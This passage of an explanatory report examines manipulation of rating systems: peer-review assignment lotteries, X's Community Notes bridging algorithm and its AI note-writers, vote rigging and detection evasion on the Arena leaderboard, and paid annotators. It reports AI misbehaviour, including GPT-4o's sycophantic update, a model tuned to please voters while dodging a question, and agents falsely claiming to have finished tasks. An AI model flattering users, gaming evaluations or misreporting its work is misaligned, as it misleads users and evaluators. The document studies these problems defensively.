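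The cap also applies to each reviewer separately, so a group can get around it. Suppose a paper needs three reviewers, and six colluders have the highest match scores for it. Each can have a 50% chance of being assigned, and those chances add up to three, so the colluders can fill every place. A ban on associates reviewing together would stop them only if the software could identify them as associates.

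### What conferences do now

OpenReview, a website many AI conferences use to manage reviewing, has offered this kind of lottery since 2021, according to *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023). The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used it in 2022 and 2023. NeurIPS first tried a lottery in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report on the conference's blog that the lottery kept 98% of the maximum score with a cap of 90%. This cap is weak protection, since a colluder could still have a 90% chance of getting the paper they want. The organisers wanted to stay close to the old method in the first year.

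NeurIPS also used a refinement from *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023), which makes the first few points of probability worth more than the last few. With a 90% cap alone, Ann would get the paper 90% of the time and Ben 10%. If the software replaces x in the total with, for example, x − x²/2, Ann gets it 53% of the time and Ben 47%, so almost equally suitable reviewers have almost equal chances. According to the 2023 paper, randomizing also makes it harder for authors to work out who reviewed them if the conference releases its data, and organisers can use the unusual pairings to estimate how well a different method of assignment would have worked.

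In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) added explicit penalties to the lottery for AAAI's 2026 conference. One discourages the software from assigning past coauthors to the same paper. Another discourages reciprocal pairs, in which two reviewers bid on each other's papers and both get them. In the first phase, the software matched 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 reviewers. The same researchers report in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* that it kept 97.2% of the maximum score. Compared with the old method, pairs of past coauthors assigned to the same paper fell from 1,028 to 158, and reciprocal pairs fell from 950 to none.

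The lottery only partly explains this. In a test on some of the data, the researchers removed the penalty for reciprocal pairs but kept the rest of the method, and 197 such pairs came back. Many of these reviewers may have been innocent, since two people in a small field can sincerely want to read each other's work. A ring of three could still avoid the penalty if Ann reviewed Ben, Ben reviewed Carla, and Carla reviewed Ann. Bids also still matter a great deal, since more than half of the reviewers who bid for at least one paper received only papers they had bid for.

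Conferences also threaten to punish colluders. Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, colluders face removal from the reviewing system and rejection of all their papers, and the organisers will inform their employers and other conferences. These penalties depend on detection, and *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* notes that no earlier research had shown that identifying collusion rings was feasible.

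### How often colluders would win

Suppose 10% of a large pool of raters collude, a lottery draws five raters for each item, and the majority decides. The chance that at least three of the five are colluders is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. In 10,000 items, the colluders would hold a majority on about 86, and they couldn't choose which. If raters can pick their own items, five colluders can take every place on any item they like, however many honest raters there are in the pool.

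| Share of the pool that colludes | Majority with 3 raters per item | With 5 raters | With 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Even if the lottery works perfectly, a small group of colluders can tilt close decisions without a majority, because honest raters may disagree. Suppose colluders make up 10% of the pool and all back the same answer, while the honest raters are evenly split between two answers. Each vote then has a 55% chance of going to the colluders' answer (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). With five raters, that answer wins 59% of the time, compared with 50% without colluders.

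The calculation also assumes that anyone in the pool can rate anything. If only 20 reviewers understand a paper's subject, four colluders among them make up 20% of the relevant pool, however large the conference is.

### Who is in the draw

A lottery draws accounts, and one person may have several. Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters includes 100 colluders. If they open 300 fake accounts, they control 400 of 1,300 accounts, or 31%. With five raters per item, that gives them a majority on about 17% of items. With 800 fake accounts, they control half the pool. Jecmen and colleagues mention real cases of authors inventing reviewers to get the assignment they wanted. OpenReview spends up to two weeks checking new profiles that lack an institutional email address. This makes fake accounts harder to create but doesn't stop colluders who use their real names.

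Who recruits the pool also matters. Gujarat's lottery drew from auditors the regulator had certified. If the factories had chosen the pool, they could have filled it with lenient auditors, and the lottery would only have decided which of them each factory got. A company that recruits all the raters of its own product has a similar advantage, even if it assigns them at random.

Bribery remains possible after the draw. A factory could have offered money to its assigned auditor, although the back-checks made accepting it riskier. Conferences have no equivalent of a back-check, because no instrument can measure a paper's merit. Jecmen and colleagues do not consider reviewers who make a deal after the software assigns them each other's papers.

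A lottery also doesn't help against a bias that most raters share. A cap makes it much harder for two or three hostile reviewers out of hundreds to be assigned every paper on a new line of research, but it can't keep hostile reviewers off those papers if they are the majority. AAAI's software favours a mix of reviewers from different parts of the world, partly to reduce shared biases, but that works only if opinions differ between regions.

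## Community Notes and its limits on writers and raters

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, deals with one-sided raters by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach researchers call bridging.

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Volunteers called contributors write short notes about misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Software then gives the note a status of Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings. Everyone on X can see Helpful notes beneath the post, but most notes never leave Needs More Ratings. By June 2025, about 1.15 million people had rated 1.87 million notes, according to data used in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

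### Rating before writing

Community Notes chooses writers based on their record as raters, whereas Slashdot mostly chose raters based on the quality of their writing. Twitter announced in 2022 that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact of zero and could write notes once it reached five. Social Media Today explains that the score depends on ratings made before a note has a status. It rises if the note's later status matches the rating and falls if the status is the opposite.

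Writers who repeatedly write notes that end up Not Helpful lower their score and can also be temporarily locked out of writing. BGR reported in *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* that in December 2022 the company extended the Rating Impact rule to people who had joined before the rule existed, because it thought the rule had greatly improved the average quality of notes.

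The software scores raters separately to decide whose ratings should count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of its documentation, gives the formula as

(s − 10h) / t,

where t is the number of eligible ratings a person has made, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is the number of highly abusive notes the person called helpful. A rating is eligible only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status. (After 48 hours, X publishes everyone's ratings.)

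The software scores the notes twice, and the second round includes only people with at least ten ratings and a score of 0.66 or more. Someone with 12 eligible ratings, nine of which matched, scores 0.75 and is included. With seven matches, the score is 0.58 and the software excludes that person's ratings from the second round. Calling one abusive note helpful would lower the score as much as losing ten matches.

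### Marking raters against the outcome

Slashdot used meta-moderators for this job, but they saw each rating before judging it, which made it easy to agree. X's score avoids that problem because raters must rate a note before they know the result, and it takes up nobody's time.

X's score covers only ratings of notes that end up Helpful or Not Helpful, which were 12% of notes in the data that *Gaming Consensus* analysed (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). A human second opinion can cover any rating. It can also recognise when a rater was right and the majority wrong, whereas X's formula does not count that rater's rating as a match.

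The score also rewards agreement, so contributors could in principle all do well by rating every note "helpful", as the CrowdGrader students did with full marks. Nothing like this has happened, since 37% of ratings are "not helpful". But a single lazy rater might still pass. Selvam and colleagues count 145,000 Helpful notes and 73,300 Not Helpful ones, so someone who rated a random selection of decided notes and always chose "helpful" would match the outcome 66% of the time, almost exactly the pass mark.

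### A small example of bridging

The software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is the rater's tendency to be generous, and i_n is how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n. It is positive when the two have the same sign, which raises the predicted rating for notes from the rater's own side. The software infers the viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without any data on people's politics. It fits all these numbers together to make its predictions match the ratings as closely as possible.

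A note becomes Helpful only if its own term, i_n, is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

Suppose the general mean is 0.17, the raters are neither generous nor harsh, and their viewpoints are +1 or −1. Two notes each receive 20 ratings, of which 16 are "helpful":

| | "Helpful" from the +1 side | "Helpful" from the −1 side | Note's own term | Note's viewpoint |
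|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Bridging note | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.63 | 0 |

For the one-sided note, the prediction has to be 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Solving 0.17 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.17 + i_n − f_n = 0 gives i_n = 0.33 and f_n = 0.50, so the note fails both tests. The other note has an average rating of 0.8 from each group, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.8 − 0.17 = 0.63, well above the threshold. Under a simple majority vote, both notes would have had the same result.

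Agreement across a divide doesn't make a note true, although one study that X's engineers cite found 97% of the COVID-19 notes it examined entirely accurate. A more obvious problem is that true notes can fail to pass. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. State officials and the Associated Press disputed the claims, fact-checkers quickly wrote them up, and both people and bots submitted notes, but none of the notes passed.

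### Waiting for enough ratings

The example left out a penalty that the software puts on large values, which makes it cautious about notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works as if every note started with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has k real ratings and its own term would otherwise be r, the penalty reduces that term to about

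r × k / (k + 8.97).

The bridging note's 0.63 therefore becomes 0.43 with 20 ratings, which is still enough. With ten ratings in the same proportions it would be 0.33, and the note would have to wait. Even a note that everyone called helpful would need nine ratings to pass under these assumptions. That is close to what X sees in practice. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, put the effective minimum at about ten ratings for Helpful and five for Not Helpful. (This Miller works at X and did not help invent peer prediction.)

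The penalty makes it harder for a few friends, or a lucky run of early ratings, to get a note published. But many good notes never collect enough ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every check except the threshold for the note's own term. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings as favourable as the ones they already had. Waiting longer seldom helped, since 69% of the older notes in that third received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first three days. The software fixes a note's status permanently after two weeks.

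Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 8.3% of all notes written up to January 2025 became Helpful, after an average delay of 26 hours. The typical delay is shorter. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 report from an American think tank, found that half of the notes that got a verdict got it within about six hours, while one in ten took nearly two days. Six hours is still late for a popular post. Laprevotte cites research in which notes appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had occurred.

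Some of the delay is deliberate. According to X's documentation, X holds every note that qualifies as Helpful for at least 30 more minutes to collect further ratings. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status, the hold can last up to three hours. This stops notes from appearing and then vanishing.

Low publication rates may also drive volunteers away. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of writers who started in early 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% in late 2024. Other things changed on X in that time, but writers whose notes never appear are less likely to continue.

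### Quotas for AI writers

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes, but only people rate them. This could easily have made the shortage of ratings worse, since a bot can write far more notes than volunteers can read. Miller and colleagues base their design on the premise that "contributor attention is a finite resource".

A bot cannot earn its place by rating, so X tests its writing instead. Its 50 most recent practice notes have to pass three automatic checks:

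- At least 95% must have working links.
- A classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%.
- A model trained on past ratings scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may fall below the bottom twentieth.

The third check is lenient and seems meant to keep out hopeless bots before they take up anyone's time. By June 2026, 65 bot accounts had begun this process and 32 of them had published a note for rating.

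After that, a bot's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful ones, divided by its total number of notes. If 15 of a bot's last 100 notes were Helpful, 5 were Not Helpful and 80 were undecided, its hit rate is 10%. One version of the calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writing about obscure posts doesn't lower a bot's hit rate.

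| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Slashdot gave every rater the same five points, whereas X sets a bot's daily limit on notes by its hit rate, the percentage of its notes rated Helpful minus the percentage rated Not Helpful. The limit rises much faster than the hit rate. A bot with a 10% hit rate can add a net five Helpful notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate can add 100. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, human writers average 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. A bot with that record would get the minimum limit of about five notes a day.

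Quotas can also fall quickly. If three of a bot's last five decided notes were Not Helpful, its limit drops to five a day, and if eight of the last ten were, it drops to two. A bot that suddenly improves can't write more than five times its recent daily average. X also limits which posts bots can see: new bots see only the few hundred a day for which users have most clearly requested notes, while successful bots can choose from more than 24,000.

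These rules reward bots for predicting what raters will accept. The largest bot, X's own Community Writer, runs on a version of the Grok language model that X trained on notes people had found helpful. In June 2026 it drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, some of them more than once, and its filters dropped roughly five in six. The Community Writer checks the ratings on its posted notes every minute and may delete a note after as few as three ratings if approval looks unlikely. Filtering and deleting notes saves raters' time, but a correct note on a bitterly disputed subject may disappear before many people have seen it, or never be posted.

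X also lets people and AI write notes together. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a pilot in which a contributor with a strong record can flag a post, an AI system drafts the note, and raters rate the draft and suggest changes.

### Who writes the notes now

Bots went from a small minority to writing most of the visible notes within about a year.

| Period | Writers | Share of Helpful notes |
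|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% |
| Early May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% |
| September 2026 | X's six Community Writer accounts | 55% |

The first figure comes from R Street and the third from Miller and colleagues. The news site Indicator reported the May figure when most people still thought the bots belonged to hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta and two of Indicator's journalists pointed out in *Briefing* (2026) that X itself ran the six accounts behind more than 90% of all AI notes.

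DiResta and her co-authors object that Community Notes was supposed to take the power to decide what is misleading away from the company, and that X has regained much of it. They accept that human raters still have to approve every note and that X's notes may simply be better. But X can use its own models and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. X can also afford to draft tens of thousands of notes that nobody will see.

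Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer runs outside X's internal systems, uses only the tools open to other developers, and faces the same tests and quotas. But equal rules don't remove the cost advantage. A quota based on success also lets successful writers write more, so it is a poor defence against concentration. If a single company's bots overlook some kind of false claim and nobody else writes a note about it, raters have nothing to approve.

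People still write many of those notes. In June, 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI note, and 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues think that in the second group, people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some may also have stopped looking for posts to correct because a bot usually writes a note first. R Street found no fall in the number of human notes up to March 2026, but X's bots were far less dominant then.

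### Are the AI notes better?

R Street found that over seven months, 18.0% of AI notes became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that were rated either Helpful or Not Helpful, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were Helpful. AI notes also used fewer of the scarce ratings, at 304 for each published note compared with 908 for human notes.

The advantage held for political notes, where 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes passed, so bots don't succeed only by avoiding politics. But they may still pick easier posts within politics. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker tested a single AI writer in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) and got the opposite result in their full sample, with 13.1% of AI notes and 18.0% of human notes becoming Helpful. Their bot tended to submit later and so collected fewer ratings, which the software penalises. It still did better than 85%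 of individual human writers.

By September 2026, about 9% of notes by X's bots became Helpful, counting deleted notes, according to DiResta and her co-authors. That is half the rate R Street found earlier for AI writers, and lower than the rate of some of the most prolific human writers. The bots have become less selective since then, or raters have become harder to please. Even so, the extra notes have reached readers. The number of Helpful notes per day, from people and bots together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

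Raters' main objection to AI notes is that they are unnecessary. In R Street's data, raters gave this reason in half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. One bot correctly identified where a meme character came from but failed to detect that the post was a joke.

These systems are also trained and selected for success with raters. AI notes are longer than human ones, cite more sources and sound more neutral. Those are good qualities in a fact-check, but a busy rater can notice them without opening the links. Earlier research on RLHF found that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing. None of these success rates measures accuracy separately from rater approval.

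The bots' success could also weaken the check on raters. X labels AI notes, so a rater could call every one of them helpful without reading it. In R Street's data, that rater would have matched the verdict 89% of the time, far above the 66% needed to stay in the second round.

### Bad raters in a simulation

People may already have tried to manipulate the system. Indicator described a coordinated effort that seems to have reduced the visible notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and other accounts linked to his Conservative Party. It isn't clear who organised it.

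Nobody knows which real notes deserved to pass, so Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on 20,000 invented notes whose true helpfulness they had set. The 10,750 simulated raters behaved as X's formula assumes, with one number describing each rater's generosity and another describing their viewpoint. Some were "bad raters", who recognised truly helpful notes and rated them as honest raters would rate unhelpful ones.

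When about 12% of raters always misbehaved in this way, without coordinating, the few notes that got through were all unhelpful. If they misbehaved only 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to have the same effect. Groups that targeted only one side's notes needed about 20% of raters to block all of them, and the other side's notes were unaffected. The attack was easier when raters were polarised or chose notes by viewpoint. Depending on the mix, between 5% and 19% of raters could then block nine in ten of the targeted notes.

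The score that compares raters with the outcome identified most bad raters while they were rare. It stopped working when they made up about 12% of raters, because they were changing the outcome and so their ratings matched it. Spot checks would not have this weakness, but they would need evaluators whom both sides trusted, and X set up Community Notes largely to avoid relying on such evaluators.

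The system also made many mistakes with honest raters. It failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes in the most favourable of the realistic simulations, and more than 40% in most of the others. In a much easier test, where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. The notes in that test also varied less in quality, but the smaller number of ratings per note in the realistic simulations probably explains much of the difference.

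The percentages are hard to apply to X. The simulation assigned notes mostly at random, whereas real contributors choose what to rate. Five percent of X's 1.15 million raters would be about 58,000 people, and a conspiracy that large seems unlikely, but on a note with 20 ratings, four people are 20% of the raters. Small groups that pick their targets could therefore matter more than the simulation suggests. However, the simulated bad raters could always tell which notes were helpful, which makes the simulated attack stronger than a real one.

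### Feigned disagreement

Truong and colleagues studied people who block good notes. Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, studied the opposite danger, that a group might push a poor note through by pretending to come from different sides. This is harder under bridging than under a simple vote count, because support from one side counts for little. But the software infers people's viewpoints only from their past ratings, which can be misleading.

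Using X's historical data, they estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. Lower-quality notes were those with at least ten ratings and a below-median score. The estimate covers only the core formula and treats each note's other ratings as fixed, although a bad note that became visible might quickly attract objections.

X's other defences include software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together and a model that predicts whether a note will lose its status, partly from sudden bursts of ratings. The waiting period gives other people time to respond, and the 48-hour delay in publishing the data makes it harder to follow the scores as they change. Selvam and colleagues report that X has also introduced measures against the weakness they found. Four of these researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the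 system well but are also assessing their employer's product.

### Publishing by precedent

Most of these defences require more ratings or more time, which Community Notes already lacks. To publish notes sooner without setting a new standard, Laprevotte proposes that X publish any note backed by stronger evidence than some notes it has already published.

The rule summarises the evidence for a note in eight numbers, four for each side of the divide: how strongly raters supported it, how strongly they opposed it, how many rated it, and how many of those raters hold views far from the centre. It measures support and opposition against each rater's usual generosity. To pass, a new note must do at least as well on all eight numbers as each of several previously published notes, for example five. It fails if any rejected note did at least as well as it on all eight. It also needs a minimum amount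 of support, equivalent to about eight typical ratings, and must still pass when one hypothetical rating of the most hostile kind is added.

Under X's formula, another "helpful" rating can sometimes lower a note's score, for example if the rater was likely to approve anyway. A note never loses its place under the precedent rule because of a rating more favourable than the rater's usual level.

Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have published 75.4% of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 that X did not. Raters from a population sample judged the added notes about as helpful as those that X published but the rule would not have. If X published about 9% of the notes, its usual rate, the rule would have increased the number of published notes by roughly a fifth.

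For notes that both methods published, the rule was typically only 0.9 hours faster. A replay also can't show how people would have reacted to seeing different notes, or whether manipulators would have adapted to the new rule.

The guarantee against one hostile rating offers little protection from an organised group. The rule also relies on X's estimates of which side each rater is on, and raters could still distort those estimates by feigning disagreement. If a group did get a weak note published, that note would become a precedent for others.

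## Open public votes on chatbots

Arena, a website that ranks AI models, lets almost anyone vote, even if they have never rated anything before. X, by contrast, includes a rater's opinion in the final round of scoring only after they have made at least ten ratings.

University researchers launched the site as Chatbot Arena in May 2023, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). It was later renamed LMArena, became a company in 2025, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted 240,000 votes in early 2024 (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By June 2026, Arena had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

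### Two answers and one vote

A visitor types a question, and the site picks two models and shows their answers as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing A, B, a tie, or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that voters' standards have risen over the years. Higher standards need not change the ranking much, since a stricter voter can still say which of two answers is better.

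Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind most reward models, to all the votes at once. On the scale described by Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, a model that leads another by d points should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. The top scores are now very close. In early September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly roundup, the first model had 1507 points, the second 1505 and the twelfth 1489. The first should therefore beat the second 50.3% of the time and the twelfth 52.6% of the time. The top two scores have margins of error of 4 or 5 points, so they are effectively tied.

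Visitors to Arena can vote as often as they like, but votes cast after the models' names appear don't count, according to its *FAQ*. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a new model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the ranking.

### Who uses the votes, and who pays

The votes can also help companies train their models. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, offered early data to companies that wanted to improve their models. Under the current policy, companies can test unreleased models under codenames, and Arena shares the conversations with them for the same purpose. LMArena told its users in 2025 that their preferences had already changed how companies trained models and which models they released. These sources don't show how much weight any particular company gives the votes in training, but the data are clearly useful for it. In *The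 Leaderboard Illusion*, adding Arena data to a model's training made it win more often on a test designed to resemble Arena.

Arena also earns its money from the industry it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service earns revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and that AI developers are among the customers. This is a milder version of the problem in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors, because Arena's voters don't work for the AI companies and don't know whose answer they are judging. But Arena decides which models appear and how often, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 61.4% of the data went to companies with proprietary models. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer that.

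Private testing can also inflate a model's score through luck. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, scores each with a margin of error of 5 points, and releases the one that scores highest. On average, its score will be about 4 points too high, which is twice the gap between first and second place. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release. Those votes should remove the effect of luck, though the company keeps what it learned from the tests.

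### How many votes move a model

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers to find out how easily someone could rig the ranking. They ran simulations on 1,670,250 past votes from 477,322 people, an average of 3.5 votes each, rather than on the live site. Hiding the models' names gave limited protection, because the researchers could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer.

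| Change in the simulated ranking | Dishonest votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd place to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model from fifth place to first took less than 0.2% of all votes. According to the paper's text, moving a model one place takes under 1,000 votes, but pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took more than three times that. That model already had 77,509 votes, so each new vote made less difference.

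Arena chooses the pairs, so a dishonest voter has to ask roughly 65 questions before the intended model turns up. A lottery gives a scientific conference the same protection, but Min and colleagues found that it is weaker on Arena, which calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can also change the position of a third. In their simulations, 20,000 new votes raised a model by about four places on average when the manipulator used only contests that included it, and by about ten when the manipulator used every contest. Many of these gains were in the lower part of the ranking, where a few places mean little. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, meant to be closer to real conditions, the average gain was three to five places.

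Arena's growth may not have made manipulation much harder, because its 82 million votes are spread over many models and several rankings, and each new model starts with none. In September 2026, the leading model had 27,189 votes and the second had 72,099. Both counts are within the range for the top five models in the simulation, which had between 14,514 and 77,509.

When Huang and colleagues published their study, Arena's developers knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking. This is only weak evidence that there had been none, since the most successful manipulators would look like ordinary voters.

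### What a cap is worth when accounts are cheap

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulation by adding the price of the accounts, the cost of each question or vote, and a fixed cost of preparation. If each account is limited to m actions and the manipulator needs N, the accounts cost

(N / m, rounded up) × the price of one account.

Without any defences, one account would be enough, and the researchers put the total cost at about $440. (Arena has always had some defences.)

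If Arena capped each account at 100 questions, moving a model from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. These would cost $206 at 10 cents each, or $10,300 at $5 each. Halving the cap would double the number of accounts needed and their total cost, but it would also halve the most an honest user could contribute. If the cap reset each day, a manipulator could use 206 accounts for ten days instead.

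A per-person cap does little unless the site can tell people apart. Slashdot's limit of five moderation points was effective partly because new accounts had to wait weeks before receiving any. Huang and colleagues recommend requiring logins tied to an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Most honest visitors already have one of these, but a manipulator would need to obtain hundreds. Logins may also change the votes, because people may ask different questions when they are not anonymous.

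Rejecting repeated questions could matter more. Huang and colleagues estimate that it would add about $2.20 to the cost of each action, or roughly $450,000 to the cost of moving a model from fifth place to first. This estimate is probably too high, because Min and colleagues could still recognise models from their answers to new questions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a milder rule from July 2025, which keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common questions and removes about 10% of all votes.

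Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In the simulations, this kind of detection caught crude manipulators but missed those who imitated normal voters. Min and colleagues found that a manipulator who disguised some of the votes could cut the detection rate to 20% and still keep more than 85% of the gain. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking so that manipulators who imitate it can be detected, though this would give everyone else a less accurate ranking.

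Min and colleagues also tried discarding individual votes. The strictest version ignored any win by a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, and it reduced the manipulator's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. It would also discard many honest votes. If one model should beat another 75% of the time, a quarter of honest voters will prefer the weaker one, and none of their votes would count. A model that early voters had underrated would struggle to recover.

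Removing unusual voters carries a similar risk. Someone who consistently prefers short, blunt answers may look unusual but be honest, and a ranking meant to reflect the public's preferences should include that person's votes.

### When most voters like flattery

None of these defences helps if honest voters share a bad habit. Such a habit can also affect training. OpenAI, for example, trained a GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then withdrew it in April 2025 because it was sycophantic.

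OpenAI had good reason to use people's clicks, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage before restoring the old version. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

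OpenAI's account doesn't mention manipulation or give figures on how evenly the clicks were spread among users. Even if a few people had supplied most of the clicks, limiting those people would have solved only part of the problem. Suppose 1,000 users each choose between flattering and blunt answers. Twenty of them click 100 times each and pick the flattering answer 90% of the time. The other 980 click once each, and 60% pick the flattering answer.

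| Limit per user | Enthusiasts' share of clicks | Clicks for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 80% |
| Five clicks | 9% | 63% |
| One click | 2% | 61% |

Rationing almost eliminates the enthusiasts' extra influence, but the flattering answer still wins. A chatbot then trained to give whichever answer scores higher may flatter people nearly every time, even though 39% of the clicks went to the blunt answer.

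Bridging, X's method for dealing with one-sided raters, wouldn't help much either. Flattery could win approval from both sides, because people with opposite political views may both enjoy hearing that they are right. Having somebody else judge the answer might help more, since a stranger has less reason to enjoy a compliment meant for the person who asked. On Arena, however, only the person who wrote the question votes on text answers, and in March 2026 Arena adopted the same rule for videos, which other people could previously vote on too.

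Arena can use statistics to correct for some habits that voters share. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into contests between two models, and found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each habit to its formula, much as X's formula accounts for raters' viewpoints. This works well for screen position, which has nothing to do with quality. Flattery is harder to correct for, because a good answer should agree with the user when the user is right, and someone has to check the facts to know whether that is the case.

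It isn't clear how often Arena's voters pick the worse answer. Chiang and colleagues found in 2024 that the site's votes agreed well with experts' votes. Surge AI, which sells labels from hired raters and so has an interest in criticising volunteers, later checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It says voters reward answers that look impressive over correct ones. Its best-known example is a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that it says Meta tuned for the leaderboard. When asked for the time, the model replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but avoided answering. If voters liked such replies, Meta could have raised the model's rank without tampering with the votes.

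Arena now also publishes rankings that depend less on people's opinions. In June 2026 it introduced one for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for users. This ranking takes into account user behaviour, such as whether people download the resulting files or have to try again. In October Arena added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. An agent that pleases its user by pretending to have done the work should do badly on that index if Arena detects the false claim.

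OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its failed update. Its pre-release checks had not included a test for sycophancy. The company has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour, like those its expert testers had raised, block a release even when user trials go well.

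## Paid annotators whose labels train AI models

Arena takes votes from almost anyone, but AI companies choose the people they pay to label training data. The companies can test applicants, check annotators' work and dismiss annotators. They also decide how much work each person gets, and in some projects a few people have done most of the labeling.

### Choosing and checking hired raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT, its early chatbot-style model, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Applicants ranked answers, flagged sensitive text and wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers compared the rankings and flags with their own. Once hired, raters could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Even so, two raters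 preferred the same answer only 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% in a separate group that OpenAI kept for testing.

Raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, and OpenAI trained the reward model on all of them, so one careless ranking could affect 36 labels. To keep the data varied, the company used at most about 200 prompts from any one customer organisation, but it described no similar limit for raters.

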